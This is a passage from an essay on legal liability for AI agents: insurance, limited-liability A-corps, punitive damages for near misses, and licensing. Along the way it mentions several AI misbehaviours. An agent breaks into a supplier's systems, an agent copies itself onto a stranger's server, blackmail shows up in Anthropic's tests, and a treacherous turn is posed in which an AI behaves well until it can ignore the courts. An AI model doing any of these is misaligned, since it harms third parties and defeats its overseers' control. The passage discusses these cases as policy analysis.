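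Agents' violations are also harder to insure against than house fires, because agents that share a model can all fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers whose agents occasionally leak a supplier's prices, and each leak costs $4,000. If the leaks are independent and the insurer expects about 500 a year, it can collect $2 million in premiums to pay for them. But if an update to the shared model makes every deployer's agent leak in the same week, the insurer owes $40 million.

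### Limited liability for A-corps

Arbel and colleagues would generally give A-corps limited liability, so that owners could lose only what they had put in. People could use this to make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. Suppose the furniture maker puts its purchasing agent in an A-corp with $10,000. After the break-in, the supplier can collect only $10,000 of its $60,000. When the furniture maker was liable for everything, the $500 password block saved it $900 a year. Now the block saves it only $150 a year, so it's no longer worth buying.

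An owner can limit its liability by splitting a business among several companies with few assets, as some taxi owners did decades ago. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. The company that owned it had only two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. Its shareholder, Carlton, allegedly had nine other similar companies. New York's highest court held that the company's lack of money wasn't enough to make Carlton pay personally. A-corps could be even easier to multiply than taxi companies, although Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage this.

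They reply that owners with limited liability can still be liable in some cases. Courts can already make owners pay if the owners give a company far too little money, mix its money with their own or use the company for fraud. An owner who told the agent to do something wrong, or was negligent in creating it, would also be personally liable. They want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps. They also think limited liability would encourage people to register, but are willing to drop it if experience shows that owners should pay more.

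The supplier might therefore still recover its money by proving that the furniture maker was negligent in leaving out the password block. But that would bring back the expensive argument about who was careless, over a claim of $50,000. Arbel and colleagues expect businesses in high-stakes deals to avoid A-corps with too little money. That helps people who choose to deal with an agent, but not someone whose systems it breaks into. The registry could require more capital or insurance from A-corps with riskier permissions, such as logging into other firms' systems, and very little from those that can only compare prices.

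### Charging for near misses

Some possible harms are too large for even the richest developer to pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that such harms account for most of the expected harm from AI. He proposes making developers pay in advance through punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that courts would add them when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for and that is correlated with an uninsurable risk.

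Suppose a fault in a developer's agents has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but if the catastrophe happened, the victims could collect almost none of the $1 trillion. Suppose the same fault also causes a smaller incident every two years on average, in which an agent copies itself onto a stranger's server and does $500,000 of damage. If each of these incidents led to $20 million in punitive damages, the developer would pay an average of $10 million a year for the catastrophic risk. A $30 million fix would then pay for itself in about three years. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

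The one-in-100,000 chance would be very hard to prove in court. If the true chance were one in a million, the developer would pay ten times too much. American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they exceed nine times the compensation, and in this example they are 40 times the compensation.

The developer might also eliminate small incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, much as Anthropic's narrow training nearly ended blackmail in the tests but left other misbehaviour in place. Courts could reduce this problem by reserving the largest awards for incidents that are hard to prevent without also reducing the risk of catastrophe. But if the catastrophe is likely to come without any smaller incidents first, there will be no earlier lawsuit in which a court could make the developer pay for that risk.

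### Harms that no payment can follow

The case for rules before deployment is strongest when the harm is too large to pay for and may come without warning. However little money the start-up has, a regulator could require it to buy the $50,000 safety check before running its agent. A licensing system would go further and forbid the release of a powerful model until the regulator approved it.

Liability would be particularly weak against an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to ignore the courts. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn, and critics might worry that A-corps would make it easier by letting AI systems build up resources. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would keep those resources where authorities could see and seize them. AI systems would also have a legal way to pursue their goals, and A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would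 have reasons to defend it. All of this might make a treacherous turn less likely, but nobody could collect damages after a successful one.

Opponents of licensing answer that regulators may not know which precautions to require. Shavell made the same point about safety rules in 1986, and added that a company following the rules doesn't pay for the harm it still causes. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which usually knows its model better than any official. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil agrees that current tort law is inadequate for very large harms, but thinks changes such as the punitive damages he proposes could fix this.

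Licensing could also protect large developers from competitors that can't afford the approval process, and it wouldn't stop people from using open-weight models they have already downloaded. Developers might train their models to pass the regulator's tests without making them much safer. Supporters of licensing can reply that courts are even less likely to stop a bad release, since they normally act only after someone has been hurt.

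Much of the disagreement is about how much risk a review would remove. Suppose a new model would be worth $10 million a day to its users. A 60-day review would then cost them $600 million. If the model could do $1 trillion of harm, the review is worth it if it lowers the chance of that harm by more than six in 10,000, but nobody has good evidence on whether it would. For a purchasing agent whose worst likely failure is a $60,000 break-in, a 60-day review would almost never be worth it.
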